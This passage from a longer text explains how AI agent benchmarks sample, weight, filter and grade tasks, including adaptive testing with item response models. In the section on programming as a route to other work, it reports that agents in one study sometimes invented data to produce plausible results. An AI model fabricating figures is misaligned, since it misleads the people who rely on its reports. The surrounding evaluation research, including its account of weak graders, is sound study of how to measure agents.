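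Builders draw tasks from a list called the *sampling frame*. A firm can use its own records of finished jobs. No such records exist for a whole economy, so builders often use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through short task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries".

O*NET lists kinds of work but doesn't measure how much of each people do. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,464 O*NET statements into 18 activities. Analysis has 1,732 statements and emergency response has 212, but people don't necessarily do eight times as much analysis. O*NET does rate each task's importance and frequency within an occupation. To estimate amounts of work, a task suite's builder has to combine those ratings with employment and pay figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

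An occupation's name is also a poor guide to the work a task involves. Hua and colleagues point out that compiling a table of figures from several reports can be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, which have different standards. They recommend that benchmarks report the activity as well as the occupation.

### Which work existing benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work in 1,016 US occupations. It arranges O*NET's data in two trees. One divides work by domain, starting with 23 job families such as management and legal work. The other divides it into 41 activities, such as getting information, under four headings: taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output.

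GPT-5 read each task's instructions and chose every applicable branch of the two trees. To save money, the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. On a random sample of 90 tasks, human annotators and GPT-5 agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each domain with the number of US workers in it and with their total pay.

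Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the benchmarks but makes up only an estimated 7.6% of employment. The benchmarks include very few tasks from other domains, even though people in those domains do most of their work on computers.

| Domain | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
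| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Total pay doesn't explain the pattern either. Management is one of the most valuable domains, yet it gets little attention, as does low-paid work such as personal care. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour work whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check.

The benchmarks are just as uneven across activities. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by the activity's importance. The average share across all 41 activities is 2.4%, so these two are about as common as the average activity, but the benchmarks test the rest very little. They include almost no interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

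Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the activities. These figures are generous, because a branch counts as covered if it has even one task. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has the broadest coverage of any one benchmark, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of activities. SWE-bench covers 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of activities.

The exact shares depend partly on the sampling. The study used 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks and 860 of ColBench's 20,020. It also does not weight tasks by how much attention developers pay to each benchmark. Its results for physical work are especially uncertain because it includes only two benchmarks of that kind.

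One defence of focusing on programming is that an agent can use software to do other kinds of work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent frameworks on 16 tasks and found some support for this. The agents wrote programs for essentially everything, including visual design. But their work was worse than the humans', and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. A benchmark of bug repairs would probably not reveal that an agent makes up figures in a financial report.

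### Three suites and three populations

GDPval, JobBench and OccuBench all aim to test professional work, but their builders selected that work in different ways.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) selects occupations by economic value. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counts as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation based on their own work, and five tasks per occupation are public.

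The suite covers only part of the work of these 44 occupations because it leaves out physical work and tasks that require proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or 14%. They are not a random sample, since the experts chose what to write about. Reviewers gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they rated each task separately. If every expert in an occupation had submitted a typical quarterly report, each task could score 5 even though the suite missed the rest of the occupation's work.

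Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *JobBench* based on what workers want to delegate. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like an AI agent to take over each duty in their occupation. The researchers chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and high total pay. They kept the duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into digital tasks with gradable results.

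The two approaches can produce quite different tasks for the same occupation. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from an already assembled packet of sources. Reporters in the survey most wanted help with checking facts, so JobBench's task is to compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance and find where the levels exceed the limits. An employer deciding where automation would save the most money may find GDPval more useful, because JobBench excludes duties that workers would prefer to keep.

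*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to cover jobs for which no public test environment exists, such as emergency department triage or customs processing. It has 100 job scenarios in ten industry categories, and language models generate the tasks and simulate the software that the agent operates. The number of scenarios per category ranges from 19 for business to four for science and doesn't reflect employment or pay. The tasks are best described as a sample of professional situations that a language model can simulate.

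| | GDPval | JobBench | OccuBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Economic value | Workers' wish to delegate | Job scenarios |
| Writers of the tasks | Professionals, from their own work | Annotators, with AI help | Language models |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 130 | 382 |
| Score | Share of outputs at least as good as an expert's | Weighted share of grading rubrics passed | Share of tasks completed |

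GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on the main part of JobBench. The two scores measure success differently, so the gap doesn't show how much the choice of population matters. A GDPval output can match an expert's despite some errors, while missing one criterion in a JobBench rubric loses all the credit for that rubric. Difficulty also has a large effect. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on an easier set of JobBench tasks from the same occupations than on the main part.

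On OccuBench, the best model depended on the industry. GPT-5.2 led overall with 79.6%, but Qwen 3.5 Plus led in commerce by 81% to 67%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led in education. The average category has only 38 tasks, so some of these leads may be due to chance.

### What happens when builders drop tasks

OccuBench ran trial versions of each task several times and discarded those that the trial agent always or never completed. If a task had several levels of difficulty, it kept the level with the lowest success rate. This selection makes the suite better at distinguishing between agents, but it changes what the score estimates.

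In a hypothetical example, 40% of the tasks in a population are routine, 40% are moderately hard and 20% are very hard. The builder uses two agents, D and E, to decide which tasks to drop, and then tests a new agent, F.

| Tasks | Share of population | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Very hard | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
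| Score on the whole population | | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Score on the tasks kept | | 70% | 50% | 75% |

Only the moderately hard tasks remain, because D and E both solve every routine task and fail every very hard one. D's lead over E grows from 8 points to 20, but the order of D and F reverses because F occasionally fails routine tasks and the suite no longer contains any.

If the builder reports how many tasks of each kind were dropped, readers can recover the original score for the agents used in the trial. D's original score is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.68, or 68%. The same calculation would give F 70% instead of 66%, because it counts every routine task as solved and F fails some of them.

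When a builder chooses the level with the lowest success rate after only a few trial runs, that rate is partly bad luck, so the builder keeps some tasks that are easier than they appeared.

Tasks that no agent solves need a close look because they may be impossible. JobBench pooled trial runs from different agents and kept a task only if the runs together passed more than 90% of its rubrics. The best single agent still scored only 45.9% on the remaining tasks. But this rule also removes valid tasks that are beyond all current agents, and a suite needs those to measure future progress. Having a human expert attempt the unsolved tasks would cost more, but it would separate the impossible ones from the merely difficult ones.

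### Building an environment around the task

A real employee has to find the relevant files among many others, while a benchmark task usually comes with a small set that its author picked out. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this preselection helps agents.

They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from historical records that a real company had donated. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, and each selected the files an agent would need for each task. In half of the 192 runs, the agent received one expert's selection. In the other half, it could see everything the employee doing the job could have seen on that date. For four of the tasks, this was 775 files, while the experts typically selected about nine.

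The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the full set, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). Almost all of the difference arose because the agents found the evidence less often with the full set. They read the necessary material for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with the full set. When they found it, they met the criterion 82.7% of the time with the selected files and 84.2% with the full set, so the extra files did little harm apart from making the search harder.

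Selecting the files also changed the comparison between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set and by 7.7 with the selected files. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Claude's advantage comes from its ability to find evidence, which a prepared packet doesn't test. The overall order of the three agents stayed the same, but the best agent differed between the two environments in three of the eight tasks. Each of these results rests on only 20 to 56 graded criteria per agent in each environment, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

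Giving agents files selected by experts can also make a task harder. When the task was to defend a validation report, agents scored 13 points lower with the selected files, although they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help an agent interpret the evidence. In another task, one expert left out a file that all 14 criteria required and added it only after a check.

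Hua and Lian also report that switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, but chance could explain this difference. The largest change, 13.3 points, occurred in a task on shelf life for which both experts had picked the same files, so it can only reflect chance variation between runs. If all the criteria in a task were independent and equally likely to be met, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 6.6 points across the eight tasks. Differences in difficulty between criteria would lower that figure, and correlated errors within a run would raise it. The experiment gives good reason to test agents with realistic file collections, but it doesn't establish that the choice of expert matters.

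A different problem with simulated environments is that the simulator can make mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested eight agents on OccuBench with three language models as simulators. The agents averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, which had also helped create the tasks, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. In one emergency-department task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms. The agent moved a patient into one of them and failed, because the grader required the room that another patient had just left. The rankings were more stable than the scores. The Gemini and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order.

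### Writing graders, and the pull towards easy checks

A grader can check less than the task requires. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty, correctly formatted file in the right place. None compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, one of which uploaded five made-up users, and all three passed. Adding a single check made all three fail. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test.

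Hua and colleagues call this an *evaluation gap*, because the task explicitly requires something that the grader doesn't check. They distinguish it from a *scope boundary*, where the missing requirement belongs to a wider process that the benchmark isn't meant to cover. For example, one GDPval task is to design a risk assessment form for grant applicants. In practice, someone would also have to approve and archive the form, but the task ends when the agent delivers it. An evaluation gap calls for a better grader, while a scope boundary only limits the conclusions one can draw from the score.

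Thorough grading can take a lot of experts' time. For GDPval's main results, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts compare each one with a human's work. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. The 220 tasks required 1,980 comparisons per model, which took more than an hour each on average. By contrast, a language model can grade a full run of JobBench for about two dollars. Realistic environments also require time and money. The eight tasks in WorkWorlds took about 110 hours of experts' time, and the whole experiment cost roughly $18,000.

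These costs push builders towards tasks that are short, clearly specified and automatically checkable, which can make agents look better than they would on the full range of work. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse with instructions cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find the data. METR found that models do worse on work requiring judgement, which suggests that favouring checkable tasks also makes agents look better. A builder who can afford expert grading for only some tasks could use it on a random sample of the work that programs can't check, instead of dropping that work.

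### Weights for work that changes

GDPval selects its 44 occupations by economic value, but a plain average over its public set weights them equally. The set has five tasks for each occupation, so each occupation gets about 2.3% of the weight, whatever its total pay.

Employment and pay also give different weights. Suppose one occupation has a million workers who each earn $50,000, and another has 250,000 who each earn $200,000. Their total pay is equal, but the first has 80% of the workers. If an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks in the first occupation and 30% in the second, its score is 45% when weighted by pay and 54% when weighted by employment. Pay is the more natural weight for estimating the value of work an agent could do, while employment is better for estimating how many people's work it could affect. Neither measures how much time workers spend on each task, which would require records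 of their working hours.

Even accurate weights become outdated, because people reorganize their work when they start using agents. Suppose 70% of a firm's tasks are routine, and an agent succeeds at 90% of those and 40% of the rest, for an overall score of 75%. Once the firm has automated the routine tasks, the agent would succeed at only 40% of the work its staff still do. The agent hasn't become worse, but the 75% score now overstates how well it would do on other tasks the firm might delegate.

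New tasks also appear, particularly checking agents' work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang and colleagues found that workers who used AI to help with individual steps kept most of their usual workflow and were 24.3% faster. Those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Only a quarter of the human activities in the study involved AI tools, so these figures come from few cases. They also describe single tasks and don't show how an occupation's mix of tasks changes over the years.

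Records of how people use agents would reflect such changes sooner than an occupational database. But they mostly contain work that people already trust agents to do, so a suite based on them would leave out much of the work that agents can't yet do well. O*NET includes work that nobody delegates yet, but it describes jobs as they were when its data were collected. A builder could use both, taking the range of tasks from O*NET and updating the weights from recent records. Updating the weights doesn't add missing types of task, though. If checking an agent's work becomes a large part of a job and the suite has no tasks for it, someone has to write them.

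### Whether any suite can be general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. They compare benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms follow no system and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside, so adding more rooms would not make the museum complete.

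Raji and colleagues call some AI tests "samples of convenience". Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. The GLUE team collected 30 proposals from colleagues and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file formats. Raji and colleagues object both to the selection and to the idea that a fixed collection of data could represent something as open-ended as understanding language.

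Better sampling can answer the first objection. If a suite is a random sample of the tasks that a firm's accountants completed last year, the agent's average score on it estimates its success rate on all those tasks, with a calculable margin of error. The suite doesn't need to contain every task, just as a pollster doesn't need to question every voter. Raji and colleagues would have little objection to this, since they recommend benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks".

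The second objection is harder to answer. Last year's accounting tasks form a definite set, even if nobody has a complete list, but the tasks that require "reasoning" or "general intelligence" do not, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. A high score on a broad suite may still be evidence of such an ability, but showing this requires a theory of what the ability is and evidence of how well the score predicts success outside the suite.

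GDPval falls between these two cases. It specifies which occupations and kinds of work it covers, but experts chose the example tasks, and a margin of error calculated from those tasks doesn't account for any bias in that choice. GPT-5.4's 83.0% is therefore good evidence that the model's output often matches an expert's on self-contained digital assignments with clear instructions, but it doesn't estimate how much of the work in those occupations the model can do.

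## Choosing which existing tasks to run

Running a whole suite for every new agent can be slow and expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the median cost of running one agent on each of seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and these medians add up to about $790. The most expensive run, on GAIA, cost $2,829. Evaluators can save money by running only part of a suite. A random sample is the simplest choice, and its pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the full score. But it usually includes tasks that nearly every agent solves or nearly every agent fails, which reveal little about a new agent. Results from earlier agents can help evaluators choose more informative tasks.

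### The adaptive-testing algorithm

*Computerized adaptive testing* comes from education, where a program gives each student easier or harder questions depending on the student's earlier answers. To use it on agents, an evaluator needs tasks whose difficulties are already known from other agents' results. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from an estimate of the agent's ability.
2. Among the tasks not yet run, pick the one with the most information about that ability.
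3. Run the task and record success or failure.
4. Update the estimate.
5. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the budget is spent. Otherwise, return to step 2.

"Information" here means *Fisher information*, which measures how much a result is expected to narrow down the ability. In the one-parameter item response model, a task's information is

I(θ) = p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of success for an agent of ability θ. Information is highest, at 0.25, when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. A task with a 95% predicted success rate has an information of only 0.0475, so it takes about five such tasks to learn as much as from one with even odds. The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

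Suppose a suite has five tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The evaluator knows nothing about the new agent except that abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The starting estimate of the agent's ability is therefore 0, and the task of difficulty 0 is the most informative. The agent runs it and succeeds.

The new estimate is the ability that best fits both this result and the starting distribution. With a standard normal prior, it is the value of θ that solves

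θ = sum of (result − p) over all the tasks run so far

where each result is 1 or 0. After one success on the task of difficulty 0, the equation is θ = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−θ), and the solution is about 0.40. The table shows the information of the four remaining tasks at that ability.

| Difficulty | Predicted success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 92% | 0.08 |
| −1 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.23 |
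| 2 | 17% | 0.14 |

The task of difficulty 1 therefore comes next. If the agent fails it, the estimate drops to 0.16 and the task of difficulty −1 follows. If the agent succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.84 and the task of difficulty 2 follows.

A useful estimate takes many more tasks than this. With the same prior, a standard error of 0.3 requires at least 41 tasks, even if the agent has a 50% chance of success on each. The 95% margin is then about ±0.6, so on a task with an estimated success rate of 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

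Adaptive choice helps most with agents that are unusually strong or weak, provided the suite contains enough tasks at their level. If a suite has equal numbers of tasks at the five difficulties above, a random task has an average information of 0.17 for an agent of ability 0 and 0.12 for an agent of ability 2. With even odds of success on every task, an adaptive test would need about two-thirds as many tasks for the first agent and half as many for the second.

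In the two-parameter model, the information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination. A task with a discrimination of 2 can provide four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1, so the algorithm strongly favours tasks that appear to separate agents sharply. Some of those tasks appear to do so only by chance. If a task's true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value, as in the worse result of the split-half test in the first section, its peak information is about 8% (0.28²) of what the evaluator expects. The test would then stop too early and report too small a margin of error.

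### Why the raw pass rate misleads

An adaptive test picks tasks that the agent has an even chance of solving, so every agent's pass rate tends towards one half. On equal numbers of tasks at the five difficulties, two agents with abilities of −1 and 2 would solve about 33% and 81%. In a long adaptive test with plenty of tasks at each level, the first would mostly receive tasks of difficulty −1 and the second tasks of difficulty 2. Both would solve about half, so the difference between them would show in the difficulty of their tasks and not in their pass rates.

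The evaluator can report the estimated ability instead, but a buyer usually wants to know how many tasks an agent would complete. If tasks within each group were chosen at random, weighting the results can estimate that number. Suppose a suite has 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. The evaluator draws five from each group, and the agent solves all five easy tasks and one hard one. Its raw pass rate is 60%. Each easy task in the sample represents 18 in the suite, and each hard one represents 2, so the estimated number of successes is 5 × 18 + 1 × 2 = 92 out of 100.

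Weighting removes the bias from unequal selection, but it doesn't make the estimate precise. An agent that could solve only 80% of the easy tasks would still solve all five in the sample about a third of the time. If it could solve 20% of the hard ones, its true score would be 74%. The easy tasks affect the score most because they make up 90% of the suite, so the tasks that reveal most about an agent's ability aren't always the best ones for estimating its score. For example, if the agent's true success rates were 95% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, the most precise estimate from ten runs would come from about eight easy tasks and two hard ones.

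The weights also require every task to have had a known chance of selection, and a program that always takes the most informative task gives many tasks no chance at all. The usual solution is to let the item response model fill in the missing results. The estimated score is

(observed successes + sum of predicted probabilities for the tasks not run) / number of tasks in the suite

In the five-task example, suppose the agent solves the task of difficulty 0, fails the one of difficulty 1, and then stops. Its estimated ability is 0.16, and the predicted success rates on the other three tasks are 90%, 76% and 14%. The estimated score is (1 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.76 + 0.14) / 5, or 56%. Unlike an estimate from a weighted random sample, this one depends on the model's predictions being accurate.

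The raw pass rate can be misleading. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) estimated agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20 tasks per agent. The raw pass rate differed from the full score by an average of 7.3 percentage points when the tasks were chosen randomly and 13.2 points when they were chosen adaptively. Using an item response model to estimate scores from the adaptively chosen tasks reduced the average error to 3.9 points.

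### Rankings hold up better than scores

Ndzomga tested a simpler method that chooses the same tasks for every agent. It keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts. In this range p(1 − p) is at least 0.21, so each task provides at least 84% of the maximum information for a typical agent.

The study covers Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Ndzomga tested how well a subset of tasks would work for new agents by repeatedly setting some agents aside, selecting tasks using the others, and predicting the results of those set aside. In some tests, the agents set aside used a scaffold that none of the others used, or had joined the leaderboard later.

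The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation between the predicted and full rankings was 0.95 for single held-out agents, 0.93 for new scaffolds and 0.95 for later agents. The filter didn't work on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga measured score prediction with R², the share of the variation in full-benchmark scores that the predictions explain. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 for single held-out agents, 0.65 for new scaffolds and 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents was held out. The rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which method would be best.

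The filter's advantage over random choice varied widely by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the filter and random choice both had an average correlation of 0.98. On Online-Mind2Web, the filter averaged 0.92 and random samples averaged 0.81, but individual random samples ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, so relying on just one risks a poor ranking. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst strategy overall, with an average correlation of 0.64, because a task that almost every agent fails can't separate them.

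The tests may overstate how reliable the rankings are, for two reasons. The selected tasks are also part of the full suite, and both rankings use the same runs, so good or bad luck on those tasks affects both rankings in the same way. The benchmarks also mix strong and weak agents, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, applied a similar filter to SWE-bench Pro, running only the 73 of its 730 tasks on which earlier agents' success rates were closest to 50%. The resulting ranking of 14 agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on all the tasks, but the raw pass rate differed from the full score by 22.8 points on average. Tasks of middle difficulty probably exaggerate the differences between agents, because strong agents solve nearly all of them and weak agents almost none.

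A regression fitted to earlier agents' results reduced the error from 22.8 points to 3.4 without any further runs, but it made the ranking less accurate, lowering the Kendall correlation from 0.97 to 0.87. For a reduced suite, Ndzomga recommends reporting either ranks alone or regression estimates with margins of error. Ranks may be enough for a leaderboard, but a buyer can't learn from them how often an agent will succeed.

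A fixed filter also becomes outdated as agents improve. A task that half of the earlier agents solved may be trivial for a much stronger agent. Ndzomga suggests running the full suite from time to time and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. The method needs full results from at least five to ten agents to start, and about 15 for stable rankings.

### Adaptive tests in practice

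Researchers tried adaptive testing on language models before they applied it to agents. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted an item response model to results from 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks. It then evaluated six other models at different stages of their training. With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive estimates fluctuated less than half as much between training stages as those from a fixed subset of the same size, and they better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the smaller fluctuations to the adaptive choice of questions and the better predictions to the item response model.

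ATLAS, another adaptive test for language models from 2025, also selects questions by Fisher information. When Chen and colleagues adapted it to coding agents and ran 10% of the tasks, its average error was 1.0 points on the full SWE-bench but 7.7 on SWE-bench Pro. A plain random sample had an error of only 3.8 points on SWE-bench Pro.

The starting estimate can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Ge and colleagues tested adaptive choice on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents. Each agent's model and scaffold had appeared in the earlier results, but never together. They set each agent's starting estimate to the sum of its model's and scaffold's abilities, then measured how far the current estimate was from the ability calculated from the whole benchmark.

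Before the agent had run any tasks, the average error was 0.79 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a true success rate of 50% into a prediction of 31% or 69%. Choosing tasks at random, with only a vague starting estimate, took about ten tasks to reach the same error. By about 40 of the 500 tasks, all the methods had similar errors. Much of the early saving therefore came from existing knowledge of the model and scaffold, which an evaluator won't have for an entirely new model.

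*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports results from everyday use at Meta, where an agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers test each new version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The paper uses 287 test runs from the first 28 days to estimate the questions' properties and another 287 from the next 24 days to compare selection methods. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

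| Questions run | Random | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With ten questions, the one-dimensional adaptive test was no better than random choice, and with 50 it was clearly worse. The version that measures several abilities had half the error of random choice with ten questions and did best throughout. It favours questions that depend on abilities the test has not yet measured well. A one-dimensional test can keep choosing questions that depend on the same narrow skill, if their difficulty is right, and then apply the result to all other skills.

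Hofmann and colleagues had also tried modeling several abilities, but this worked worse than modeling a single ability for each benchmark. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues compared models that varied widely in general strength. Successive versions of one agent may be about equally strong overall and differ mainly in what they are good at, which a single ability can't represent.

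Despite these results, Meta adopted the fixed subsets. To build a 100-question subset, She and Lin sorted the benchmark by difficulty, divided it into 100 nearly equal groups and took the middle question from each. Every version of the agent answers the same questions, so developers can see which ones a change has fixed or broken. The questions can also run in parallel, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for each result before choosing the next task. If each task takes half an hour, 40 tasks take 20 hours one after another but half an hour in parallel. Choosing tasks in batches of ten would reduce the wait to two hours, but the test would update its estimate less often.

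The fixed subsets also worked for other agents. On 299 runs from five other families of agents, 200 fixed questions gave an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random samples of the same size. But all the results come from one company and one benchmark, and She and Lin tested only the fixed subsets on other agents.

They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent almost always passed or almost always failed, and running only the rest. This was less accurate than random sampling. When the evaluator ran 69% of the questions, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of about the same size. This is likely because reusing old results misses any real improvement or decline on those questions.

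### Why the advantage changes with the length of the test

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares choosing questions adaptively with choosing them at random on eight safety benchmarks for language models. On three of them, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 questions, the reduction in error was 4% to 21%, and with 50, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

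This is probably because the two methods make different kinds of error. The chance error in a random sample keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Adaptive choice reduces chance error faster, but if the item response model has the wrong difficulties or assumes too few abilities, the resulting error may not shrink. Adaptive choice also uses up the most informative questions first, so later ones add less.

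At Meta, the one-dimensional test showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than random choice at first and better from 150 questions on. This is probably because 150 questions were already 29% of the benchmark, so real results had replaced a substantial part of the model's predictions, and the remaining questions were increasingly ones the model could predict with confidence. When a test covers only a small fraction of a suite, the estimate relies much more on the model.

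Another way to improve an adaptive test is to choose tasks that help estimate an agent's full score instead of its ability. Chen and colleagues put tasks in the same group if every earlier agent had the same result on all of them. A result on one task then changes the predictions for the rest of its group. The program picks the task with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the full score, so it favours large groups. With 10% of the tasks, the average error across four versions of SWE-bench was 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 points when tasks were chosen at random and the same estimation method was used.

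This approach also checks tasks that ordinary adaptive testing would almost never run. On the full SWE-bench, about 41% of the tasks had never been solved by any earlier agent. Accounting for uncertainty about each group's success rate raised the share of runs spent on these tasks from 0.2% to 13%, and the average error on this benchmark fell from 1.3 points to 0.7. The held-out agents solved just under 2% of these tasks, so checking them rarely found a success. But a program that never checks them would miss a new agent that could solve many of them.

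### Learning from how an agent works

The methods so far use only success or failure, but each run also leaves a *trace*, a record of the agent's actions and their results. Two agents may fail the same task in different ways. One may find the faulty code but repair it badly, while the other never opens the right file. Johnson and Helm tested whether such differences help predict a score.

For each task, a language model writes six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code and how it checked its repair. The model then summarizes every trace under these headings, and another program converts the summaries into numbers. Agents with similar numbers have worked in similar ways. The new agent's predicted score depends on the scores of the earlier agents it most resembles. Johnson and Helm combine this prediction with one from an item response model.

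The table shows the average error for SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points. For each prediction, Johnson and Helm left out all earlier agents built on the same family of models.

| Tasks run | Choice of tasks | Item response model alone | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | Random | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 | Adaptive | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | Adaptive | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Predicting the average score for every agent would give an error of 13.9 points, so knowing whether an agent passed one random task adds little. The trace of that attempt adds much more, but traces no longer improve the estimate after 20 adaptively chosen tasks.

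They helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they reduced the error after one random task from 13.7 to 12.2 points. The item response model alone was the most accurate at deciding which of two agents was better on that benchmark, at every test length. The method also needs an archive of traces from many earlier agents, and its advantage shrinks when the archive is small. Johnson and Helm tested only one model as the summarizer, because a provider banned their account on suspicion of copying another model's reasoning.

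An error of 4.8 points after five tasks is impressive, but it depends on the new agent resembling earlier ones. An agent's score is harder to predict if it works in an unfamiliar way or does unusually well on one kind of task. Five tasks are also too few to show which kinds of work an agent does well.

### Keeping results for each type of task

An adaptive test that estimates one overall ability can leave out an entire type of task. Suppose a suite has coding, web and office tasks, and the coding tasks are closest in difficulty to an agent's estimated ability. All 30 tasks chosen for that agent might then be coding tasks. The evaluator would have to predict the agent's success rate on web tasks from the results of earlier agents that did similarly well at coding. If the predicted rate is 60%, the true rate is 30%, and web tasks make up 20% of the suite, this error raises the estimated overall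 score by 6 points. That may be tolerable in the overall score, but the 30-point error on web tasks would badly mislead a buyer who needs a web agent.

A *quota* prevents this by fixing the number of tasks of each type in advance. With 30 runs, the evaluator could assign ten each to coding, web and office tasks, choose tasks adaptively within each type, and estimate ability separately for each. The item response model can then predict the results of the tasks that weren't run, and the evaluator can weight the types by the target mix to get an overall score.

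*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives some evidence that dedicated tests preserve detail. A 25-question test of truthfulness predicted the ranking of models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. A test with 25 questions chosen from all eight benchmarks together had a correlation of only 0.60. Both tests were fixed in advance, but an adaptive test that mixed all the benchmarks would probably show a similar drop.

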